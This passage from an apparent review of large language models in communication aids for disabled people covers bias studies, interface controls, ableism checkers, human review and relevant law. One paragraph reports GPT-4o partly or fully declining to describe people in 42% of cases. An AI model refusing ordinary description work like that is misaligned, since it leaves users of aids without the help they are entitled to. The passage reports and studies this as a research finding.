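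The researchers then built a custom version of GPT-4. They didn't retrain the model, but gave it written instructions to draw on knowledge of disability justice, avoid assumptions and support fair hiring. Both versions compared each pair of CVs ten times:

| Disability named on the longer CV | Times it ranked first, ordinary GPT-4 | Times it ranked first, with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
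| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 60 | 15 | 37 |

The instructions more than doubled the number of correct rankings but did not improve those for depression. With ten trials each, only the improvements for deafness and disability in general were individually statistically significant. GPT-4 was also somewhat erratic, preferring one of two identical CVs in three of ten trials.

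The longer CV was always the better one, so the experiment can't show whether the instructions made GPT-4 fairer or just more favourable to any mention of disability. A better test would include some pairs in which the CV that mentions disability is weaker. The instructed version also kept some of the old reasoning. One explanation treated a focus on disability justice as a sign that the candidate might have less experience in other areas.

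These results are from an early version of GPT-4 and a single CV, but later work also supports giving models instructions. In a preliminary experiment by Panda and colleagues, disability-aware prompts improved answers to their AccessEval questions. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, tested 15 models that describe images. Each model described 200 computer-generated pictures of people, first with a neutral request and then with requests that said the person might have a particular type of disability.

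The second kind of request often led models to invent feelings or difficulties. In one example from the researchers, a person working at a desk becomes "seemingly withdrawn and tense" once the request mentions mental health. Another language model compared the descriptions and found such unsupported inferences in 39% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94% for Gemma 3 4B. Asking a model to describe someone "considering they may have" a disorder invites speculation, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary requests.

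Targeted instructions reduced the unsupported inferences, often by 30 to 60 percentage points, although some results got worse. Preference fine-tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers with the better one marked, reportedly also led to improvements.

A model that rarely makes unsupported inferences may also describe too little. GPT-4o made such inferences in only 3% of cases, but it partly or completely declined to describe the person in 42%. An AAC app this cautious might suggest nothing when a user wanted to talk about a photograph of a friend in a wheelchair. Developers who test a new instruction therefore need to count missing suggestions as well as biased ones.

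### Controls on the screen

Interface design can make a model's errors easier to reject. Weinberg's app let him accept part of a suggestion, which he did in 39 of the 153 messages where he accepted anything. Without that option, he would have had to reject those suggestions or delete the unwanted words.

He could also turn suggestions off with a toggle at the top of the screen. He did this on a camping trip, when the lack of mobile signal made the model too slow for conversation. On the subway, he waited until the next station so that the model could help him explain his research. A toggle suits someone who can tap it easily, but it requires an extra selection from a person who selects with their eyes or a single switch. The software therefore needs to remember the setting or let the user choose a default for each situation.

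*I, Robot?* also proposes software that uses typing rhythm and pauses to infer whether the user already knows what to say. It could then offer less to someone who has a sentence in mind and more to someone who is still thinking. This may be unreliable for other AAC users, who may pause because their muscles are tired or the eye tracker has lost their gaze.

Another way to limit the model's contribution is to have it predict letters and leave the words to the user. In the program Dasher, the user steers a cursor through boxes containing letters, and more likely letters get bigger boxes. A wrong prediction makes the right letter slower to reach, but it can't add a claim the user didn't make.

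Large language models need some adjustment to predict single letters because they predict tokens, which are often longer than a letter. When the user had typed "yeste", a simple calculation gave "r" a probability of only 0.5%, probably because the model had rarely seen "yesterday" split at that point. Gaines and Vertanen removed the unfinished word, had the model generate it again, and kept only the versions that began with the letters already typed. This raised the probability of "r" to 99.99%. The user still has to spell out every word, so letter prediction saves much less effort than a good sentence suggestion.

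The screen can also hide unaccepted suggestions from onlookers, who might otherwise mistake them for the user's words, as Weinberg's friends did. A device with a second screen facing the listener could show only the words the user had accepted. On a phone, suggestions could stay hidden until the user asked for one, though this would add a tap. A blind participant in the memory study already reads privately by turning off the phone's screen and speech and using a braille display.

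The evidence for these controls is thin, since most of it comes from Weinberg, who didn't compare his app with a version without them. But none of the controls requires a better model, and users can ignore any they dislike, so developers have little reason to wait for larger studies before offering them.

### Can a second model recognise ableism?

A developer could also have a second model check each suggestion and block or correct anything ableist before the user sees it. Three studies tested whether models can recognise ableism, and their results seem to conflict.

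*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* compared how four language models and 130 disabled people rated comments for ableism on a scale from 1 to 10. There were 200 comments, mostly from social media, and 25 of them were not ableist. Each person rated up to ten of the comments. Disabled people gave the ableist comments an average of 7.2. Llama 3.1 (7.3) and GPT-4 (7.7) came close, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was higher at 8.2 and Gemini Flash was lower at 5.5.

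Similar averages can hide disagreement about particular comments. In one comment, someone objected to a slur against people with dwarfism and said that the word still hurts them. Disabled people rated this comment 1.3 for ableism, but Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A checker that made this mistake could stop an AAC user from objecting to an insult.

Another 40 disabled people judged the models' explanations and found many of them vague or judgmental. One comment was that someone with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, would not succeed in science. GPT-4's explanation was that the comment discourages the person and reinforces stereotypes, and one reviewer called this explanation "really generic". In their own explanation, a disabled participant pointed out that plenty of people with dyscalculia do succeed.

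In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) found more serious errors in four small open models. The models relied heavily on keywords when classifying 2,121 sentences as ableist or not ableist towards autistic people. They often flagged "aspie" even when autistic writers used it to describe themselves. They also classified sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness as not ableist, although the researchers had supplied 58 examples of such language that people had labelled anti-autistic.

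One sentence compared talking to non-autistic people to playing chess with a colour the writer couldn't see. Only Gemma 2 recognised this as a harmless figure of speech. DeepSeek's explanation was that the sentence "normalizes autism by comparing it to invisibility", which makes little sense.

The most favourable result comes from *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4o write seven short stories about disabled characters. Then 110 disabled people with some training in diversity or disability issues marked ableist phrases, explained them and suggested corrections. The researchers combined the participants' answers into one set of notes for each story, and GPT-4o produced another set.

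Just over 100 other disabled people then evaluated both sets, which the researchers presented as the work of AI. On average, they agreed with 72.3% of the judgments in each set. When asked which they preferred, 43.9% chose GPT-4o's notes, 23.4% chose the human ones, and the rest had no preference.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked people to judge. In the first two studies, people judged the original text, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those judgments. Smith and colleagues instead showed people notes and asked whether they agreed with them. It is easier to agree with a reasonable explanation than to come up with it independently, and readers may not notice an ableist phrase that the notes leave out.

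The studies also used different texts. Smith and colleagues used only stories in which at least two of three disabled readers had found ableism, so GPT-4o was never tested on a harmless story. The other studies included harmless sentences that models wrongly flagged. A story also gives context that a single comment lacks.

Format probably explains part of the preference for GPT-4o. Its notes were short and consistent, while the human notes combined several people's views and sometimes contained corrections that didn't match the explanations. One skilled human editor might have done better. In contrast, Rizvi and colleagues told their models to explain each decision in under five words, which leaves almost no room for context. Their models were also much smaller than GPT-4o, and current models would probably handle the chess sentence easily.

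Better models won't settle every disagreement about what is ableist, because disabled people disagree about it themselves. In one of the stories, a blind woman makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment", and a third of participants considered that sentence ableist. Smith and colleagues measured agreement among their human annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.40 across the seven stories.

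Corrections can also remove too much. One participant complained that GPT-4o had removed a character's deafness from a story and made the portrayal less rich. On a communication aid, the same kind of correction could delete a fact that users wanted to mention about themselves.

Several participants wanted more than one possible correction and a reminder that judgments about ableism are subjective. These features would suit an author editing a story, or a teacher or clinician preparing vocabulary in advance, better than an AAC user in the middle of a conversation.

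Labelled examples might make a checker more accurate. They helped little in *Beyond Keywords*, but in tests for *ABLEist* they generally made a model better at detecting particular kinds of ableism.

Even a fairly accurate checker can block more good suggestions than bad ones. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 suggestions are ableist, and the checker catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It removes 16 ableist suggestions and 98 harmless ones. Users never see those 98, so they can't report the mistakes to the developer.

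### What no text checker can know

A second model that checks the output has no more information about the user's intention than the first. If one woman types "coffee" to order one and another types it to cancel hers, the checker receives the same keyword and the same sentence, "I'd like a coffee", in both cases. Whether it accepts or rejects the sentence, it will be wrong for one of them, however capable it is. Past orders would make a correct guess more likely, but they are private, and a woman who usually cancels may want a coffee today.

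A checker is more reliable when it compares a suggestion with something the user has already said. If the user types "cancel coffee" and the suggested sentence orders one, the contradiction is visible in the text. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* proposes similarly checking an assistant's advice against any limits the user has described. This check could have caught a warning that one participant received while researching a medication. The assistant advised them not to stand up too quickly, although they had already told it about the condition that prevents them from standing.

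## Who should check the output, and under what rules?

AAC users should normally have the final say over their own messages, because only they know what they meant. But some users can't read the suggestions, and no user can tell from their own screen whether a product stereotypes disabled people in general, so other people have to check the output too. Few rules specify who should do this, since most laws on human oversight of AI don't cover communication aids.

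### Four possible reviewers

| Reviewer | Errors they can usually see | Errors they usually miss | What review costs the user | Power over the user's speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AAC user | A message that differs from what they meant or doesn't sound like them | Mistakes in text they can't understand, false facts about unfamiliar subjects, bias spread over many messages | Reading or hearing every option, often while tired | Control stays with the user |
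| A communication partner | Wrong names, wrong family facts, objects that aren't in the photograph | What the user privately meant, words too difficult for a child | Waiting, and a loss of privacy | Can block, soften or replace a message |
| A speech-language pathologist | Words at the wrong level, crowded displays, missing kinds of message | Family facts, private jokes, most of what happens between appointments | Appointments, and delay before anything changes | Often decides which device and vocabulary the user gets |
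| A panel of disabled people, before release | Stereotypes and omissions across many outputs | What any one user meant | Nothing during a conversation | Shapes the default suggestions for everyone |

Communication partners can unintentionally limit what a person says. Communication Matters' *Book of Abstracts* (2026), from a UK conference on AAC, includes an account by Zoe David, a teacher who made a communication board for every classroom activity and later adopted a boy who had never used AAC. At home she realised that she had chosen the symbols, the activities and even the food on the snack board. "I provided choice - not voice," she writes. An adult who approves AI suggestions has the same power, because the child gets only the suggestions the adult keeps, however long the list is.

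Speech-language pathologists know more about how language develops, but some users never see one. Martin and Nagalakshmi (2024) point out in *Bridging the Social & Technical Divide in Augmentative and Alternative Communication* that people who discover AAC in adulthood may have no access to a clinician. These adults can already read and write. If a clinician had to approve every AI feature, they would lose access to tools they can check themselves.

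A panel can find problems that appear only across many outputs. Suppose 20% of the messages an aid suggests are requests for help, but 30% are when the user's profile mentions a wheelchair. In ten suggestions of each kind, a reader would see about two requests and three requests, a difference that could easily be chance. With about 300 of each, a standard statistical test would detect the difference roughly four times out of five. A company can pay a panel to read 600 suggestions, but no parent or user could do that in the middle of a conversation.

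Companies need to choose panel members deliberately and include people who communicate with symbols. If a company picked 12 AAC users at random, a group that makes up a tenth of all users would have nobody on the panel 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Children can contribute too. Seven autistic children helped design an AAC app for Irish, according to Communication Matters. At the Communication Matters conference, a pupil called Esme described how her advice to school staff ("look at me", "wait", "help me get my device ready") helped shape a training course.

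A panel that sees only the finished product can ask for different wording, but it is usually too late to ask whether anyone wanted the feature. Will Wade of Smartbox and Paul Pickford, an AAC user who worked on the company's prototypes, argue in a conference abstract that users should be partners from the beginning. The abstract describes their own process and gives no results.

### When a user can check the text

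Zisk and Niemeijer compare language models with calculators. A calculator lets people skip the arithmetic they would need to notice a wrong answer, and a language model lets a learner skip the vocabulary, grammar and editing they would need to judge its sentences. A literate user already has those skills, but someone who is still learning may accept a sentence because it sounds fluent.

They also think using the tool is unlikely to teach the missing skills, and cite research in which people failed to remember what they had just written with AI. That research was about essays, so it is only indirect evidence about AAC, but the concern is reasonable. A child who always selects finished sentences gets little practice building them and may need a reviewer for longer.

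The main objection to a literacy requirement is that it could penalise people twice, because AAC users whose schools failed to teach them to read would also lose a faster way to talk. Some people who can't read can check a message by ear, as Trinity Joy did with her messages about surgery. Hearing four ten-word options takes about 16 seconds at an ordinary speaking rate, and the listener has to remember the first option while the fourth is playing. Listening can work for someone who understands speech well, but it is much less useful to a person whose aphasia affects comprehension. Users need to understand the particular sentence, and reading is one way to do that.

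Even for literate users, checking has to take less effort than typing. Zisk and Niemeijer expect the main beneficiaries to be literate people with significant motor disabilities, and rough arithmetic supports them. Suppose a user types two keywords and then reads four ten-word options, which takes 12 seconds at 200 words a minute. At 1.7 words a minute, the keywords take about 70 seconds, so the user has a message in under a minute and a half. Typing all ten words would take nearly six minutes. At 40 words a minute, the keywords take 3 seconds and the reading 12, which is exactly as long as typing the whole sentence. (This leaves out the time to select an option and wait for the model.)

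### A literate adult in conversation

When a man with ALS types with his eyes at dinner with friends, the best argument for involving his wife is that she knows the names he is trying to spell and, late in the evening, may notice before he does that the model has misinterpreted the conversation. Frisch and colleagues note that some AAC users may want familiar partners to suggest words, as long as the user makes the final choice.

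Approving his messages would be very different from suggesting words. If his wife had to approve each one, she would hear every joke before the guests did, and he could not complain about her or tell a friend something in confidence. She also doesn't know what he meant to say. Guests who saw her approving his messages might think the words were hers, a suspicion that AAC users already face.

He should therefore approve his own messages and decide when to invite her suggestions. This is harder when he is tired. Frisch and colleagues propose that software could offer longer predictions as a user gets tired, which would save effort but give the model the most influence when the user is least able to check it. They also suggest reducing the model's influence when the user starts making more corrections. This seems safer, although a very tired user may stop correcting altogether. A quick phrase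 such as "give me a minute" would also help, because it gives him time without expressing an opinion for him.

### A child's display set up by a parent

If a father photographs his four-year-old daughter feeding a goat and software suggests hotspots for the picture, there is a strong case for letting him review them. She can't read the list, he knows the goat is called Biscuit, and the farm visit would be over before a clinician could check the suggestions.

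But he may choose the words he would like to hear. He may readily approve "goat", "feed" and "thank you" but never think to add "yuck", "go away" or "my turn". Despite their relevant training, the student clinicians who tested Zastudil and colleagues' prototype included almost no social hotspots when the software made suggestions.

The father could reasonably review the words for this photograph, and a clinician could look at a sample of his displays every few weeks. The girl would also keep a set of general words, such as "no", "more" and "look", that stays available whatever the photograph shows. David's family similarly replaced the activity boards with a rich core vocabulary, meaning common words that work in many situations, and used it themselves to make comments as well as requests.

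The general words should also stay in the same place. Zisk and Niemeijer warn that editing a board disrupts motor planning, the learned movements that let a user find a word quickly. They also warn that people may not know when an AI has made the edit. Software should therefore ask before it moves an existing word.

The girl can take part in the review even though she can't read. If she ignores all five hotspots and keeps pointing at a puddle, the display needs a word for the puddle.

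### A medical message

A woman with cerebral palsy types "chest tight since lunch". Her communication aid turns this into "My chest has felt tight since lunch, but it's getting better." She typed nothing about getting better, and a nurse might leave her waiting because of it.

The case for partner review is stronger here than at dinner. She is ill and may be checking badly, the consequences could be serious, and her sister may know her medicines and medical history. But her sister can't feel what is happening in her chest. Partners may also avoid talking about pain. Amy Neville, who helped to run a project on pain and fatigue at a specialist school, told Communication Matters that partners' discomfort and uncertainty about what to say are barriers to these conversations. The project found metaphors useful for describing pain. If a partner or a model changes "my legs are full of wasps" to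 "my legs hurt", the doctor loses a clue about the kind of pain.

A patient may also need to report something about the partner, including neglect or abuse. She could not do that if the partner had to review her messages, so she needs a way to talk to the nurse alone.

It makes sense to divide the checking. Her sister or a pharmacist can check anything with an outside record, such as the name and dose of a medicine. The woman herself confirms what she feels. The nurse can compare the full sentence with the original keywords and read back one claim at a time: her chest feels tight, it started at lunch, it is getting better. Three yes-or-no answers would expose the invented part with much less effort than typing a correction.

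This works only if the patient can give a reliable yes or no. Dan Stanton, a 38-year-old man with cerebral palsy who has very little movement, could recently answer only with an inconsistent eyebrow raise. For larger decisions, his assistants developed a system in which different people separately ask him, on different days, to rate his decisions and feelings on five-point scales. Software then presents a series of options, some generated by AI, and he responds to each with "yes" or silence. The software keeps a full audit trail.

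Separate questioners are a good safeguard because one person's expectations are less likely to steer every answer, as a facilitator's can in facilitated communication. But the method is far too slow for an emergency such as chest pain. Silence could mean "no", tiredness or a failed movement. A tool of this kind also needs a "none of these" option, because the right answer may not be on the AI's list. The abstract describes the system but doesn't report a test of its accuracy.

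### Ways to make reviewers more careful

Zastudil and colleagues propose two remedies for over-reliance but did not test them. One is a prompt to reflect before saving a display, for instance on whether it contains anything personal or anything the child could say to a friend. The prompt is meant to help reviewers notice missing words, which they rarely do by themselves. Reviewers will probably get used to dismissing a prompt that appears every time, so it may work better if it appears occasionally and asks something specific about the photograph.

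The other remedy is to compare the display with good practice and explain what to change. Software can easily count hotspots and warn when there are more than the recommended four. Most of the students' AI-assisted displays fell outside the recommended range, so a warning would have interrupted people more often than not. Showing fewer suggestions at first, with the rest one tap away, would be simpler. Zastudil and colleagues also mention having the model criticise its own suggestions, which could make them more varied but would give the AI more control. Neither kind of check can establish whether a particular child is interested in a topic such as goats.

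A third option is to require a judgment before any suggestion appears. The father at the farm would have to enter two words of his own first. This would make him think before he evaluates the AI's ideas, which the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study often failed to do. Entering the words could use up all the time that suggestions saved the students, but that is worthwhile for a display the child may use for weeks.

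The same rule would be unreasonable for an AAC user in conversation, who may need more than a minute to add two words. A lighter version could ask for a single selection, such as "agree", "refuse" or "joke", before the sentences appear. This would also help the model, because a woman who selects "refuse" and types "coffee" is much less likely to get a sentence that orders it.

Users can find mistakes they missed at the time without reading the whole log. If 10% of a user's AI-assisted messages misrepresent them, a random sample of ten will include at least one of those messages 65% of the time, and a sample of 30 will 96% of the time. The sample has to be random because people remember embarrassing messages better than slightly wrong ones. Users should also be able to delete entries and decide who else can read the log. Otherwise, the log could lead them to censor themselves, as it did Weinberg.

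### Measuring more than speed

Frisch and colleagues argue that a high typing speed can hide a loss of voice or control, and that developers should measure what AAC users themselves consider important. They propose three ways to judge accuracy. Software can compare a suggestion's meaning with that of a known sentence. Users can rate how well the text matches their intention, while researchers record when they correct it and when they settle for something close enough. Researchers can also check whether the message achieved its purpose, such as getting someone to open a window.

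Correction rates are misleading without users' ratings. Suppose two aids each produce 100 messages (the figures are invented):

| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the user corrected before sending | 5 | 20 |
| Sent messages the user later rated as wrong | 15 | 3 |
| Share of errors caught in time | 25% | 87% |

Aid A's users make fewer corrections, which would make it look better in marketing, but they let through five times as many errors, perhaps because correcting them takes too many steps. The last row assumes that every correction fixed a real error. Task success has a similar weakness, since someone may open the window even if the aid made its user sound rude.

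Researchers should also measure effort separately, for example by counting switch presses, including corrections, and using questionnaires about mental workload. Frisch and colleagues add a test of difficult text, such as names, acronyms and passwords, and suggest asking people to write something they expect the software to get wrong. This is a good test for AAC because a tool can do well on common phrases and still make it hard to say anything unusual.

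Other effects take longer to appear. Diaries can record how a tool fits into someone's life over months. The Communicative Participation Item Bank, a questionnaire about how difficult people find various communication situations, could show whether users take part more easily in fast conversations. Conversation partners can say whether the timing of AI-assisted replies feels natural, but their opinion shouldn't outweigh the user's, since they may prefer conventional replies that the user dislikes.

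### What current law requires

Under *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission), providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of naming this bias in the Act. Awareness alone is weak protection, given that warnings did not stop biased autocomplete from shifting writers' opinions.

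The rule is not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that legislators postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will apply to a list of sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Most communication aids will probably fall outside both groups. INNOQ's *Annex III* lists the eight sensitive areas, which include education, employment and law enforcement but not communication aids. An aid that inferred its user's emotions from their face or voice might count, because emotion recognition is on the list. The product group includes medical devices, but only those that EU law requires an outside body to assess before sale, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. Manufacturers assess most of the lowest-risk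 medical devices themselves, and communication aids are often in that class.

Article 14 would also be a poor fit for an aid that did qualify. It is written for organisations that assign somebody to oversee the system, but a man using the aid to talk to his friends at dinner is overseeing his own speech.

A different part of the Act may affect AAC sooner. It requires providers of text generators to mark output as artificially generated in a way that software can detect, with an exception for standard editing help. The European Parliament gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for certain systems already on the market before August. Correcting a user's grammar is probably exempt, but turning "coffee" into a full sentence may not be. The mark would show that a model produced the text, but not that the user chose and approved it.

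In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires public bodies, and businesses such as private hospitals, to communicate effectively with disabled people. A public hospital must give primary consideration to the kind of aid the patient asks for. Except in an emergency, the Act's regulations bar a hospital from relying on an accompanying adult to interpret or facilitate communication unless the patient specifically requests it, the adult agrees and the arrangement is appropriate. This rule supports letting the woman with chest pain decide whether her sister takes part. But the duty to communicate effectively falls on the hospital, not on the company that made her aid, and the regulations set no accuracy standard for messages written with AI.

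### Standards and professional guidance

Canada has a standard specifically on AI and disability, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). At least 30% of the experts on the agency's technical committees are disabled people. One of the standard's goals, according to the *Summary of standard CAN-ASC-6.2:2025* (2025), is to give disabled people choices, "including the choice not to use AI". For an AAC user, that would mean being able to turn off suggestions and still have a fully working aid.

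Canada's accessibility standard for AI covers organisations that develop, buy, deploy or oversee AI, but no authority can enforce it, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*. The standard is meant for federally regulated organisations, but provinces run most of Canada's schools and hospitals, where many people get their communication aids. Those institutions would have to adopt it by choice.

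Professional guidance on AI in AAC is still at an early stage. *AI within AAC*, from the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, describes the society's conference panel, which drew on "emerging guiding-principles frameworks" for AI. In the UK, Francesca Sephton has written preliminary guidance for AAC professionals, based on interviews with four professionals and a workshop with four AAC users. The users' priorities were inclusion, transparency and control. This sample is too small to settle policy for the profession, and Sephton presents the work as a foundation for later guidance.

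### A code of practice, and who writes it

Members of the UK's AAC community discussed a code of practice at a national conference. *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)* (2024) reports broad support for the idea, along with questions about how to design a code and what to put in it.

A code could begin with rules that cost manufacturers little. It could require them to announce every new AI feature and let users refuse it, which Zisk and Niemeijer say technology companies have not always done. It could allow an adult's messages to go to a partner for approval only if the adult had asked for that, and it could give users ownership of their logs. It could also require manufacturers to publish what a panel of disabled people found before release and what the manufacturers changed as a result.

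Exams need a separate rule, because an examiner has to know what the pupil can do without the model. Rohan Slaughter, Tom Griffiths and Saff Murphy-Mann, who planned a workshop on this for the 2026 conference, suggest an "exam mode" that blocks generative AI and internet searches. The mode would have to leave the pupil's ordinary means of communication intact, including any word prediction they use every day, because without it the exam would partly test how fast they can type.

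AAC users also want a role in the research behind such rules. Martin and Nagalakshmi note that very few autistic adults take part in research on new AAC tools. Inviting AAC users to a meeting isn't enough, because composing messages with AAC takes time. If four AAC users share an hour equally and each composes 15 words a minute, each can contribute about 225 words. When Martin and Nagalakshmi interviewed autistic adults, they sent the questions in advance, encouraged people to prepare answers, and conducted one interview entirely in writing.
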